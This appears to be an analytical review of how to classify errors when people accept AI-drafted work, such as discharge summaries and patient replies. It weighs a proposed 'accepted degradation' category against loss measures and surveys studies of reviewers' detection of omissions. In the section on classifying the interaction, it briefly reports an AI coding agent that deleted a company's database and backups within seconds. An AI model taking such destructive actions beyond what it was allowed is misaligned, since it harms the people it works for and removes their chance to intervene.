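Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, give a reason to look for a kind of error beyond omission and commission, but no evidence that one exists. They use a standard model that divides automated work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and specifying an action. They argue that generative AI takes over all four at once, for untrained users and in any subject, whereas researchers established the classical effects of automation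 only with trained operators in bounded domains. This slightly overstates the contrast, because Skitka's participants were undergraduates, although her task was bounded. Pak and colleagues conclude that the classical effects might persist, intensify or change with generative AI, and that nobody yet knows which.

### A test with four parts

A usable third category needs a test that keeps it apart from the other two. Accepted degradation, as one might call it, occurs when:

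- no statement in the work is false;
- nothing that the work had to contain is missing;
- the work is worse than a stated reference standard, meaning whatever the scorer compares it with, such as the source, an earlier draft or what the user would have produced otherwise; and
- the user accepted it.

The conditions about false and missing content prevent overlap with commission and omission errors. The reference standard separates work that has become worse from work that was never going to be very good. The result is a user's error only if the user accepts it, so a clumsy draft that the doctor rewrites is a fault of the output alone.

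How much falls into this category depends heavily on the list of required content. If the hospital's rules require follow-up tests at the top of every summary, the buried X-ray breaks those rules, and a scorer could reasonably record the top line as missing content. A hospital with a detailed template would then report less accepted degradation than one with a loose template, even if their doctors signed identical summaries.

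Taken literally, the test also excludes many of the drafts that prompted it. For example, a summary that mentions an X-ray where readers could easily miss it, and also misspells one drug name, fails because the misspelling is a false statement, even though the real problem is the placement of the X-ray. It would be more practical to correct all the false and missing items first and then compare the corrected text with the reference standard. Any remaining loss is accepted degradation, and the scorer can still count the corrected items in the usual way.

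### Emphasis, quality and drift

People who worry that AI-assisted work is getting subtly worse may have any of three things in mind.

One is distorted emphasis, in which every statement is true but the weight, order or wording misrepresents the source. The buried X-ray is an example, and so is a summary that gives three sentences to the patient's good appetite and half a sentence to her fall on the ward.

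Another possible third category is lower quality, where the work represents the source fairly but is vaguer, longer or less useful than it could have been. The draft might tell the patient to "seek help if symptoms worsen", when the doctor would have told her to call if she became breathless while walking to the bathroom. The draft's advice is true and satisfies a rule that every summary must contain safety advice, but it helps the patient less than the doctor's would.

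Gradual drift is a loss that builds up over repeated edits. Suppose a doctor's notes say "probably bacterial, although the cultures grew nothing". She asks the AI system to shorten this, and it writes "probable bacterial pneumonia, cultures negative". She then asks for plainer language and gets "we treated her for a bacterial chest infection". Both versions are true, and each is a reasonable edit of the previous text, but the second leaves out the doubt about the cause.

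| Candidate | What is wrong | Natural reference standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted emphasis | True statements misrepresent the source | The source |
| Lower quality | The text is faithful but less useful | What the user would have written otherwise |
| Gradual drift | Acceptable edits add up to a worse text | The first version |

Drift describes how a text became worse, while distorted emphasis and lower quality describe what is wrong with it now, so a drifting text can end up with either or both. It can also end up with false content, for example if one more edit changes "we treated her for a bacterial infection" to "tests confirmed a bacterial infection". The text then fails the four-part test and becomes an ordinary case of commission.

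The candidates also require different checks from the user. To catch distorted emphasis, the doctor has to reread the notes and ask whether the summary gives the same impression. To catch drift, she has to compare the current draft with the first version, because comparing it with the previous one would show only small and harmless changes. She may have nothing to compare a lower-quality draft with, unless she has a good idea of what she would have written herself. A study that merges the three would therefore measure failures at three different tasks.

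### Proposals under other names

Several authors have proposed new categories for the errors associated with generative AI, but none of these categories satisfies all four conditions. Accepted degradation has no agreed name or definition.

The nearest idea to a third category is "hermeneutic" error, named after the study of interpretation. In a hermeneutic error, fluent and well-organised text hides a deeper distortion of meaning. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, contrast this with "predictive" error, such as a wrong fact or unstable reasoning. They also say that users help to produce hermeneutic errors by judging text on its form, which makes the idea closer to user error than most other proposals.

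The evidence comes from three rounds in which three evaluators, all academics in communication fields, judged answers from four chatbots. Two analysts judged the same answers and then reviewed the evaluators' feedback. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed wrong answers. In one case that resembles lower quality, a question about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat 386, but the extra length did not bring a proportionate gain in quality.

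Many of the other examples, however, contain plainly false statements. Gemini described the outcomes of a summit in Brussels that never took place, and LeChat answered the question about buses with rules for flights. Oliveira and colleagues report that errors shifted from predictive to hermeneutic over the study, but they changed both the questions and the evaluation form in every round. The shift may therefore reflect those changes rather than a change in the errors.

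Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, propose "careless speech" as a new type of harm. They consider obvious hallucinations less dangerous than subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications and biased answers in a confident tone, because these can convince even experts. Careless speech misinforms the individual reader immediately, and over the long term it erodes and homogenises what a society knows. It is broader than accepted degradation because it includes false content, and it has a different subject because it describes outputs. The four-part test also could not detect homogenisation. A thousand essays could each be as good as what the writer would have produced alone, yet be worse as a collection because they all make the same points.

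Their most helpful example for this question, which does not involve AI, is the Scots-language Wikipedia. A teenager in the United States who didn't speak Scots wrote most of it by looking up individual words in a dictionary and keeping the English sentence structure. Few people visited the site, so his work got little scrutiny. A scorer who checked it word by word could have found nothing wrong, but even if every word had been correct, the articles would have given the false impression that Scots is just English in a funny accent.

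A third proposal concerns why users make errors, not what the errors are. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, a conceptual paper without new data, introduce "AI Omission Trust", the tendency to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe, whatever the system's rate of missed cases. They distinguish it from automation bias, which they confine to cases where the AI system makes an active recommendation. But Mosier and Skitka's omission errors already included cases where the system gives no alert, so much of what is new is Karraz and Shahin's narrower definition of automation bias. They usefully point out that a hospital rule requiring doctors to record their own view before seeing the AI system's finding would not help with unflagged scans if it applied only to flagged ones.

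Another option is to broaden an existing category. MedPro's *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, guidance from an insurer, lists accepting "incorrect or suboptimal recommendations" as an error of commission. This avoids a new term, but a commission rate would then include cases in which the user followed advice that was suboptimal but not false, so two hospitals with the same rate could have very different problems.

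### Measuring loss instead of sorting errors

The rival view is that the important thing is how much worse the outcome was, and that this is better expressed as a number than as a label. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make the most developed case for this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Their tasks are simpler than drafting: a person has their own answer, sees the AI system's answer and chooses between the two.

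Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as accepting an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues object that this treats all mistakes alike. Choosing the wrong answer is close to bad luck if the person and the AI system were about equally likely to be right, but following the AI system is a serious misjudgement if it was far less likely to be right than the person. A measure of expected payoff gives the second mistake more weight, whereas a binary count weights both equally.

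An invented example shows how their measure works. A doctor classifies 100 scans as normal or abnormal. She and the AI system agree on 60 and are right about all of them. They disagree on the other 40, so exactly one of them is right each time. Of these 40 scans, 20 are sharp, and the AI system is right about 18 of them. The other 20 are blurred, and it is right about only 6. The doctor follows the AI system on 30 of these 40 scans. She ignores sharpness, so she follows it on 15 sharp scans and 15 blurred ones.

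| Way of choosing | Expected correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Always her own answer | 76 |
| Always the AI system's answer | 84 |
| The AI system on sharp scans, herself on blurred ones | 92 |
| The best she could do while following the AI system 30 times | 88 |
| What she does | 82 |

Guo and colleagues take the better of the two fixed policies as a baseline (here 84) and the best choice on the available information as a benchmark (92). The difference, which they call Δ, is 8, and it is the most that combining the doctor and the AI system could add. They then divide the doctor's shortfall into two parts:

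- Reliance loss is the cost of following the AI system too often or too rarely. It equals (92 − 88)/Δ, or 0.5.
- Discrimination loss is the cost of following it on the wrong cases. It equals (88 − 82)/Δ, or 0.75.

The total is 1.25, which is more than 1, so the doctor did worse than she would have by always following the AI system.

The example also reproduces a contradiction that Guo and colleagues find in published experiments. The doctor scored below the AI system, which suggests that she should have followed it more, but about 12 of her 18 mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that she should have followed it less. Their measure resolves this by separating two sources of loss. She relied on the AI system too much, following it in 75% of disagreements when the best policy was 50%, but she lost more by failing to tell when it was reliable. Training her to be generally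 more sceptical would address only the smaller loss. When Guo and colleagues applied the method to three well-known experiments, they found sources of loss that the original interpretations had not accounted for.

Their method does not carry over directly to drafts. Like the count of overturned judgements, it requires the person to have an answer before seeing the AI system's. It also lets the person choose only between two answers, while a doctor who edits a draft can produce something better than either the draft or her own unaided work. And a scan is normal or abnormal, while someone has to judge the quality of a summary. What does carry over is the basic idea of subtraction:

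loss = quality of the reference standard − quality of the accepted work

### A gain of 4 or a loss of 8

Suppose a panel scores discharge summaries out of 100, and a doctor's unaided summaries score 70. She accepts an AI draft that scores 74, but it would have scored 82 if she had reviewed it properly.

| Reference standard | Its score | Accepted draft | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What she would have written without AI | 70 | 74 | −4 (a gain of 4) |
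| The same draft, properly reviewed | 82 | 74 | 8 |

Both results are correct. A hospital deciding whether to use the AI system should compare 74 with 70, and will find that patients are better off with it. A hospital that already uses the system and wants to know whether its doctors review drafts well enough should compare 74 with 82.

The four-part test also depends on the choice of reference standard. The accepted draft is not degraded when compared with the unaided summary, but it may be when compared with the properly reviewed draft, provided it contains no false statements or gaps. Adding a category and switching to a scale therefore both require choosing a reference standard before scoring. If a study does not state its choice, its results can support whichever verdict its readers expect.

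The choice of comparison is harder when time is short. If the unaided summary takes 40 minutes, a proper review 20 and a quick skim 5, a doctor with only 5 minutes could not have reached either 70 or 82. It might be fairer to compare her result with what she could write from scratch in 5 minutes, which would probably score far below 70. By that standard, accepting the draft was a good decision. The loss of 8 still affects the patient, but ward staffing explains it better than the doctor's judgement does.

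### "Not as good as it could be"

A critic of the third category can say that it just means work that could be better, which describes almost everything people write, with or without AI. If the reference standard is the best possible summary, every summary a doctor signs is degraded, and the category no longer distinguishes anything.

Its defenders can reply that the reference standard need not be perfection, and that scorers can set both the standard and a minimum loss in advance. For example, if two scorers typically differ by 5 points on the same summary, a loss of 3 points on one summary is not worth recording. An average over hundreds of summaries could still reveal a loss that small, but it would not show which doctors had accepted worse work.

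This reply works well for emphasis and drift, because anyone can check the source and the first version. It works less well for lower quality, where the natural standard is a text that the user never wrote. The evaluators in Oliveira and colleagues' study often confused correctness with relevance, bias and consistency, even though they were academics working from written questions. Scorers who can't distinguish these qualities are unlikely to agree on whether a true and complete text is slightly worse than a hypothetical one.

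### One number for different faults

The scale has a different weakness, which is that the doctor can't tell from the score what to fix. A summary that doubles a dose and one with dull, repetitive prose might both score 74. Because the score averages many qualities, a well-written summary can also score well despite a dangerous error.

Guo and colleagues' division of the doctor's shortfall is a partial answer, because it shows that a measure of loss can be split into parts. But their parts describe how the user chose between answers, not what was wrong with a text. For drafts, a scorer could use the correction procedure from the four-part test. Suppose the accepted draft scores 74, correcting its false and missing items raises it to 77, and a proper review would have raised it to 82. Of the 8 points lost, 3 come from faults that the old categories cover, and 5 from emphasis, style or whatever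 else the review would have improved.

That makes the scale and the categories seem more compatible, since an editor can use the categories to decide where to look and the scale to see how much each kind of fault lowers the score. The division is only as accurate as the scores, though, and a panel may find it hard to judge a 3-point difference reliably.

### Errors that the user could not have noticed

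The remaining objection applies to both views. An error is a failure to do something that one could have done, so calling accepted degradation a user's error assumes there was a standard the user could have applied. Jovchevski and colleagues set a similar condition for automation bias, which is that evidence against the aid must have been available.

Many users of generative AI lack such a standard. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein describes an office worker who asks an AI system whether a contract clause is enforceable, skims the answer and sends an email based on it. Stein distinguishes two problems. The worker may not know what a good answer looks like, and may also see no sign of an error and so have no reason to check the answer again. Stein also says that people who know rough drafts need revision often accept an AI system's first draft as finished. The work is an opinion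 essay whose byline also credits three AI tools, and it contains no data on how common these problems are.

Someone who prefers the scale can accept the objection with little change to their view, because a loss measures the work and need not blame anyone. Defenders of the third category have to concede more. They can restrict it to users who had the reference standard available, such as a doctor with the patient's notes open. The office worker's mistake would then be relying on an answer they could not check, which is a mistake about when to use the tool. This restriction seems right, but it excludes from the category much of what people complain about when they say that AI is making work worse.

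### Classifying the interaction

Another approach is to classify what broke down between the user and the AI system, without deciding whose error it was. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this for 695 incidents involving AI agents, taken from two public databases. They use "AI agents" broadly, to include chatbots as well as systems that take actions for a user. They identified 12 failure modes in three stages: during the interaction, when something goes wrong, and over time. One incident can belong to several modes.

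They separated some modes by what the user could have done. In "no timely intervention", the failure is visible but the user has no real chance to stop it, as when a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. In "intervention or handoff failure", the user tries to regain control and can't. Neither is an omission or commission error in the original sense, because the user's attention is not the problem.

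The mode closest to the older categories is "failure goes undetected", which covers 152 of the 695 incidents, or about 22%. In one of them, a report by the consultancy Deloitte for an Australian government department contained fabricated references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found them after publication. Another mode, "accumulated behavioral drift", covers 56 incidents, but it concerns changes in how an agent behaves rather than the gradual decline of a text. In one case, customers spent three weeks persuading an agent that ran an office vending business to cut prices and give away stock, until the business went broke.

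Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe reported incidents, not how often each failure occurs. This limitation is more severe for accepted degradation, because they excluded cases without an actual failure or harm, and the databases contain only cases that somebody noticed and reported. A summary that buries an X-ray appointment would probably appear there only if the patient missed the appointment and someone traced the reason back to the draft.

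## Whether reviewers treat false statements and missing content differently

A scorer can tell false content from missing content by comparing a draft with the record it summarises. But commission and omission errors are errors by the users who review the draft. Counting them separately is more informative than a single count only if reviewers overlook false statements and missing content at different rates or for different reasons.

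### Why a gap may be harder to notice

One might expect reviewers to miss omissions more often than false statements. When the doctor in the earlier example reads that her patient takes 10 mg of a tablet, she can check the dose against the prescription chart. But if the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, nothing in it prompts her to think about one. She has to remember the allergy or come across it in the record, and then read the whole summary to be sure it isn't there.

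Checking for missing content also takes more work than checking for false statements. If the draft summary contains 25 statements and the patient's record contains 400 facts, a doctor can check for false statements with 25 comparisons. To check thoroughly for missing content, she has to decide whether the summary needs each of the 400 facts. If she has five minutes, she might finish the first check but not the second.

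However, this reasoning assumes that the doctor starts from the draft. If she ordered the six-week X-ray herself, she may notice straight away that it is missing, but overlook a wrong dose for a tablet that a colleague prescribed. How easily she notices a fault may depend more on what she already knows than on the type of fault.

A research team at Dartmouth used 146,000 real conversations to measure how closely AI-drafted replies to patients match what doctors would write. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts often skipped follow-up questions. A doctor who always asks patients with headaches about their vision would probably notice if a draft didn't ask, but a doctor who rarely asks might not. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) also describes extraneous details in the drafts. Removing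 them takes time that the doctor could spend thinking about what is missing.

The original flight experiment doesn't support the expectation either, since participants made more errors when the aid gave a wrong directive than when it gave none. But a gauge turning red still alerted participants when the aid didn't, and nothing in a draft alerts a reviewer to a missing allergy.

### Four faulty replies to patients

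Biro and colleagues published a simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 in which 20 primary-care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes briefly. One concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The table sorts the errors by the correction each seems to need.

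| Error in the draft | Correction | Type of fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A typo in the name of a medication | Change the name | False content |
| Outdated COVID-19 vaccination guidance | Replace the guidance | False content |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Add a warning to seek care at once | Missing content |
| A child's ketoacidosis dismissed as a stomach bug | Replace the advice and add an urgent warning | Both |

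Medical Economics calls only the ketoacidosis case an omission, and the wording of the drafts could change how the other cases should be classified. For example, if the reply about the blood clot told the patient not to worry, it contained false content as well. Dangerous omissions in medical advice may often come with false reassurance, because a reply that doesn't identify an emergency usually has to contain something else instead.

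In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, and only one doctor caught all four. Fifteen doctors (75%) missed the ketoacidosis. The average doctor missed two thirds of the errors, which implies that about 13 doctors (65%) missed each of the other three. The difference is only two doctors, and with a sample of 20, each rate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The study is therefore compatible with a substantial difference between false and missing content, or with none.

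The errors also differed greatly in severity. A doctor might notice a misspelled drug name, decide that the patient will understand it anyway, and send the message. A doctor would be very unlikely to knowingly do the same with the ketoacidosis error. The 65% for the typo may therefore include doctors who noticed it, while the 75% for the ketoacidosis error probably includes almost none who noticed it. If so, fewer than 65% of doctors failed to notice the typo, and the similar miss rates could hide a real difference in detection.

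The study also had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it can't show how many, if any, would have overlooked the ketoacidosis in the original message even without seeing a draft about stomach viruses.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors, or seven to nine of them, sent the faulty drafts without any changes. So six to eight of the 15 who missed the ketoacidosis had edited something else in the draft, as had roughly four to six of those who missed each of the other three errors. These doctors had presumably read at least part of the text, so a complete failure to review it can't explain all the misses.

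Biro and colleagues suggest that reviewers became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Medical Economics also lists "functional fixedness", a failure to see other diagnoses when the AI system's answer seems plausible. This could help explain why reviewers overlook missing content in particular, since a doctor has less reason to look for another cause once a draft has attributed a child's vomiting to a virus. But the study did not test this explanation, and a wrong but plausible dose might discourage checking in much the same way.

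### Edited hospital summaries

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) reports separate results for completeness and false content. The study used 100 completed admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York, each with two accounts of the patient's stay, one by the patient's clinicians and one by an AI system. Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) spent ten minutes with a patient's record and then had three minutes to improve each account, without knowing who or what had written it. This was a simulation and did not affect any patient's care.

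On average, the residents edited 31.5% of the AI system's text and 44.8% of the clinicians'. Eight attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) then compared the edited versions in pairs. Two of them judged each pair, giving 200 comparisons. They scored each pair from −10 (strongly favouring the clinicians' version) to +10 (strongly favouring the AI system's).

| Quality | Average score |
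| --- | --- |
| Complete | +3.00 |
| Cohesive | +0.70 |
| Free of false content | −0.98 |
| Concise | −1.02 |

Only the differences in completeness and false content were statistically significant. The conciseness score was slightly further from zero, but its ratings varied much more. The physicians saw no difference in false content in 129 of the 200 comparisons. They preferred the clinicians' version in 52, usually only slightly, and the AI system's in 19.

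After editing, the AI system's summaries were more complete than the clinicians' but contained somewhat more false content. This doesn't show that the residents were better at filling gaps than at correcting false statements, because Small and colleagues don't report how many faults the drafts had before the residents edited them. If the AI system's draft started with two gaps and the clinicians' with six, the AI system's version would still be more complete even if the residents filled none of them. The study compares two combinations of draft and editing, so its results can't separate the quality of the draft from the skill of the editor.

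The residents' edits leave the same ambiguity. They added an average of 197 characters to the AI system's versions and 359 to the clinicians', but removed similar amounts from both (396 and 422). Either the AI system's versions had fewer gaps to fill, or their polished text made the gaps less noticeable. The high completeness scores favour the first explanation. However, Small and colleagues defined a complete account as one that thoroughly covers the patient's initial presentation, treatment and resolution at discharge, and a summary could meet that definition but still omit a follow-up X-ray.

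Residents had already edited the AI versions in which the attending physicians found more inaccuracies, although Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* called them "drafts". This makes the result more relevant to reviewers, because the false content remained after review by a resident who had just spent ten minutes with the record.

But automation bias is only one possible explanation. Small and colleagues also mention the model's training data, how the system processed notes, the prompt and the study design, including the three-minute limit. In group discussions, the attending physicians attributed many of the errors to awkward language and events in the wrong order. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could take in only a limited amount of text, so the system gave them summaries of summaries, which often scrambled the chronology. Newer models don't need this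 workaround, so the figure for false content may be a poor guide to current systems. The study also did not assess whether any of the errors could have harmed a patient.

### Wrong advice on diagnoses

Experimenters can control the errors much more closely if they insert them deliberately, as Qazi and colleagues did in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, to two groups. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for one group and in none for the other.

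Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If that difference is an average across all six cases, and the errors did no harm in the three cases without them, they lowered scores in the other three by about 28 points. Some doctors never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

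This is good evidence that flawed advice makes doctors perform worse than sound advice does, even after training. But it doesn't show whether the type of flaw matters. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025), describes the inserted errors only as "deliberately flawed diagnostic information", which could mean a wrong diagnosis, a missing one, or both.

The scoring rubric might have helped distinguish the two kinds of error. Doctors earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, listing findings for and against each, choosing the most likely one and proposing next steps. Copying a wrong diagnosis would therefore lose points in a different part of the answer than forgetting a test that ChatGPT hadn't suggested. But the trial's two outcomes were an overall score and the accuracy of the top diagnosis, neither of which separates these cases.

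The doctors who received flawed advice also lacked the correct advice that the others had. A third group with no advice on the three cases would have shown how much of the 14-point difference came from being misled and how much from going without help. That would be close to a comparison between false and missing content.

Radiology provides more evidence on false statements than on missing content. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which established the system's credibility, and then did much worse on the cases where it was wrong. However, each suggestion was a single category for the mammogram, so it couldn't mention one finding and leave out another, as an AI-drafted radiology report can.

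### How known errors affect later reliance

False and missing content could also differ in how they affect a user's later trust in the system. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how errors affect people's reliance on an AI tool, although it did not compare these two kinds of error. In the experiment, 577 US adults saw the tool attempt ten diagrams. Each participant saw it fail on one, three or five of either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 if it succeeded.

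The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more, because such errors make a tool seem unpredictable.

The bids also varied less with the number of errors than one might expect. Participants who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen should have valued a turn at 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on how many errors they had seen. Between one error and five, that value falls by 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6. However, participants wrote their own instructions to the tool in the second phase, so they had some reason to expect a different success rate.

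The experiment measured participants' willingness to use the tool, not their ability to detect errors. Participants saw a summary of how often the tool had failed, so they didn't need to spot the failures. A user reviewing a draft usually has no such summary, and unnoticed errors can't reduce their trust. If users overlook omissions more often than false statements, they may keep relying on a system that mainly errs by leaving things out.

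### The same answer with a detail deleted or changed

To compare reviewers' treatment of false statements and missing content directly, researchers need texts that are identical except for the fault. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) came close to this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, although their reviewers were language models. They took a model's answers to 500 difficult questions, including problems in software engineering, maths and logic, and had Gemini 3 Flash make several corrupted copies of each.

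In one copy of an answer, an essential detail was deleted and the surrounding text smoothed over. In another, a key name or number was replaced with a related but wrong one. Two models then tried to improve the corrupted answers without any hint about what was wrong, and a separate model judged whether they had repaired the fault.

| Model that revised the answer | Repaired deleted details | Repaired swapped details |
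| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, a smaller model | 47.5% | 47.4% |

For both models, the rates for false statements and missing content are almost identical. This is the best-matched comparison among these studies, and it counts against the idea that missing content is always harder to repair. Gemini 3 Flash had inserted the faults itself, which could have affected its results, but Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern.

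People might not do the same, because a model that revises an answer can restore a missing detail without detecting that it was missing. One of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' examples is a database command for deleting inactive user accounts. The corrupted version leaves out the condition that restricts it to inactive accounts, so it would delete every account. A model that can write the command may simply write it again correctly. A doctor can't use general knowledge to restore a missing mention of a patient's penicillin allergy, so she has to remember the allergy or look it up.

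The database example also fits both labels, much like "Continue the drug" without its safety condition. Adding the missing words would repair the command, but without them it is wrong. The instruction to delete details essential to a correct or safe answer may have produced many faults like this. Omissions that leave every remaining statement true, such as a missing allergy, might be harder to catch.

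In a further check, a judge model compared original answers with their corrupted copies. It chose the original in 98.7% of cases with a deleted detail and 99.4% of cases with a swapped one. Both faults were easy to recognise alongside the complete version, which a reviewer of an ordinary draft rarely has.

### What reviewers report and what drafts contain

People who use AI summaries do notice gaps, as doctors did in the chart-review study and in a Stanford pilot that used AI-generated summaries for real patients. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that doctors in the pilot used AI-generated text in 57% of their final notes across 384 discharges, and that missing details were their main concern. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*, feedback mentioned some omissions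 and inaccuracies, but hallucinations were rare. Stanford (2026) describes the summaries as safe.

But such reports don't show how well reviewers detect each type of fault. In the earlier example of drafts with 80 gaps and 20 false claims, suppose that reviewers report 24 gaps and 15 false claims. Most of the reported faults are gaps, but the reviewers caught only 30% of the gaps and 75% of the false claims. User feedback alone can't reveal this difference because it leaves out the faults that users missed.

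Separate evaluations of the drafts can supply the missing counts. Asgari and colleagues' evaluation of clinical notes and the NOHARM benchmark both suggest that omissions are the more common error, but neither reports a detection rate. Asgari and colleagues' hallucination and omission rates may not be directly comparable, because hallucinated sentences can be counted as a share of the sentences in the note, while the omission rate may need a different denominator since missing items aren't in the note.

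The balance between completeness and accuracy also varies between systems. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians scored 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital without knowing which were AI-generated. They gave the AI system's summaries 4.5 out of 5 for completeness and the doctors' summaries 5, but found no significant difference in correctness. The NYU Langone result was roughly the reverse, with the AI system's versions scoring better on completeness and worse on accuracy. The NYU residents had edited both versions towards a written quality standard, which may partly explain the difference.

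The Dutch clinicians evidently noticed missing content, but a question about completeness on their scoring form prompted them to look for it. A doctor who simply approves a draft doesn't get that prompt.

*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* reports that reviewers praised AI-written summaries of simulated primary-care records for not leaving out important information. This praise came from the 25 of 70 cases in which the AI summary scored higher than the clinician's, so it may not apply to the rest. Reviewers also identified 11 cases of false content in the AI summaries. One summary said a doctor had increased a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor increased it because the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and the repeat blood test hadn't been done yet. A reviewer who checked only whether the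 dose had increased would have missed the error.

### A fairer comparison

None of these studies of doctors compares how well reviewers detect the two faults with everything else equal. A better experiment would start with a correct discharge summary that mentions the patient's penicillin allergy. Some doctors would review a copy that doesn't mention allergies, and others a copy that says "no known allergies". The researchers would assign the copies at random and keep the rest of the text, the patient's record and the time limit the same. They could repeat this with doses, follow-up tests and diagnoses, so that the result didn't depend on one fact.

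They should also record whether each doctor opens the allergy record. If doctors who see "no known allergies" open it more often than those who see no mention of allergies, that would support the idea that a statement prompts a check. If they open it less often, the false statement probably reassured them. The second outcome is plausible given Liu and Gao's experiment, in which language models tended to accept false assurances about code.

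Even these two faults differ slightly in severity. A family doctor may ask the patient about allergies if the summary doesn't mention them, but may not if it says "no known allergies". The researchers would therefore need independent ratings of how much harm each version could do, as well as the miss rates. They would also need an unaided control group.

The experiment would need about 325 reviews of each version to detect a difference between miss rates of 65% and 75% by the usual statistical standards. Each faulty draft in Biro and colleagues' study received 20 reviews.

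## Whether wrong emphasis and framing count as errors

A discharge summary can mention a patient's penicillin allergy, give every dose correctly and still leave the family doctor with the wrong idea of what matters. It is easiest to decide whether this is an error when the text can be compared with a source, such as a medical record, a research paper or a set of customer reviews. Without a source, a complaint about emphasis may just be a matter of taste.

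Emphasis is the weight that a text gives to each point and the order in which it presents them. Framing is wording that changes what readers infer from the same facts. Suppose a report describes a trial in which 200 people took a new migraine tablet. They had two fewer attacks a month than people who took a placebo, but 30 of them stopped taking the tablet because of dizziness. The report's conclusion gives these results equal prominence. A table near the end shows that the patients also slept slightly better and missed slightly less work. Two summaries of this report could go wrong as follows:

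- **Emphasis:** "Patients had two fewer attacks a month. They also slept better. They missed less work too, although 30 of the 200 stopped taking the tablet because of dizziness."
- **Framing:** "Patients had two fewer attacks a month. Dizziness did not stop 85% of them from taking the tablet."

Every sentence in both summaries is true, but the first puts two minor benefits ahead of the main drawback, and the second makes a drawback sound like a reassurance. An editor would fix the first by moving and cutting text, and the second by rewording it. *Framing Matters* (2026) similarly describes framing effects as differences in presentation that alter people's judgement without changing the facts.

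A difference in emphasis between a summary and its source is an error only when the summary's purpose doesn't justify it. A leaflet telling lorry drivers about a medicine, for example, might rightly put dizziness first among the side effects, even if the source doesn't.

### An expert schema that dropped "misleading"

Asking experts to criticise AI answers, then grouping their criticisms, can show whether emphasis and framing need their own category. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to questions about scientific papers. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers. A system built on Mixtral, an open-source language model, answered them using text from those papers, and the scientists wrote feedback on each answer. They and the system's developer then labelled the feedback, and the research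 team merged the 49 labels into 20 error patterns in seven categories.

Ten more scientists then tested the schema on answers about their own papers. They first criticised the answers freely, then worked through 34 questions based on the schema. The table shows the schema's types of "partially incorrect" answer and how many scientists noticed each before seeing the questions.

| Type | What is wrong | Scientists (of 10) |
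| --- | --- | --- |
| Misinterpretation | The answer misunderstands the paper | 10 |
| Basic accuracy | The outline is right but details are wrong | 8 |
| Self-contradiction | Parts of the answer conflict | 5 |
| Reference confusion | The answer mixes up sources and their content | 4 |
| Multimedia interpretation | The answer misreads a table, figure or equation | 3 |

None of these is specifically about emphasis or framing. However, the schema isn't independent evidence that the older categories are enough, because the researchers gave the scientists "errors of inclusion" and "errors of omission" as starting ideas. The researchers also defined errors of inclusion to cover irrelevant as well as false information.

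The scientists originally labelled some answers "misleading", but the team dropped this label because many types of error can mislead a reader, so being misleading is a consequence of an error and not an error itself. This makes sense for a developer, who needs to know what to fix. For example, one answer correctly named four measurements of a microphone's performance but left out the measurement conditions, such as the frequency and sound pressure used for calibration. The scientists thought this would mislead readers, and the schema records the cause as an omission.

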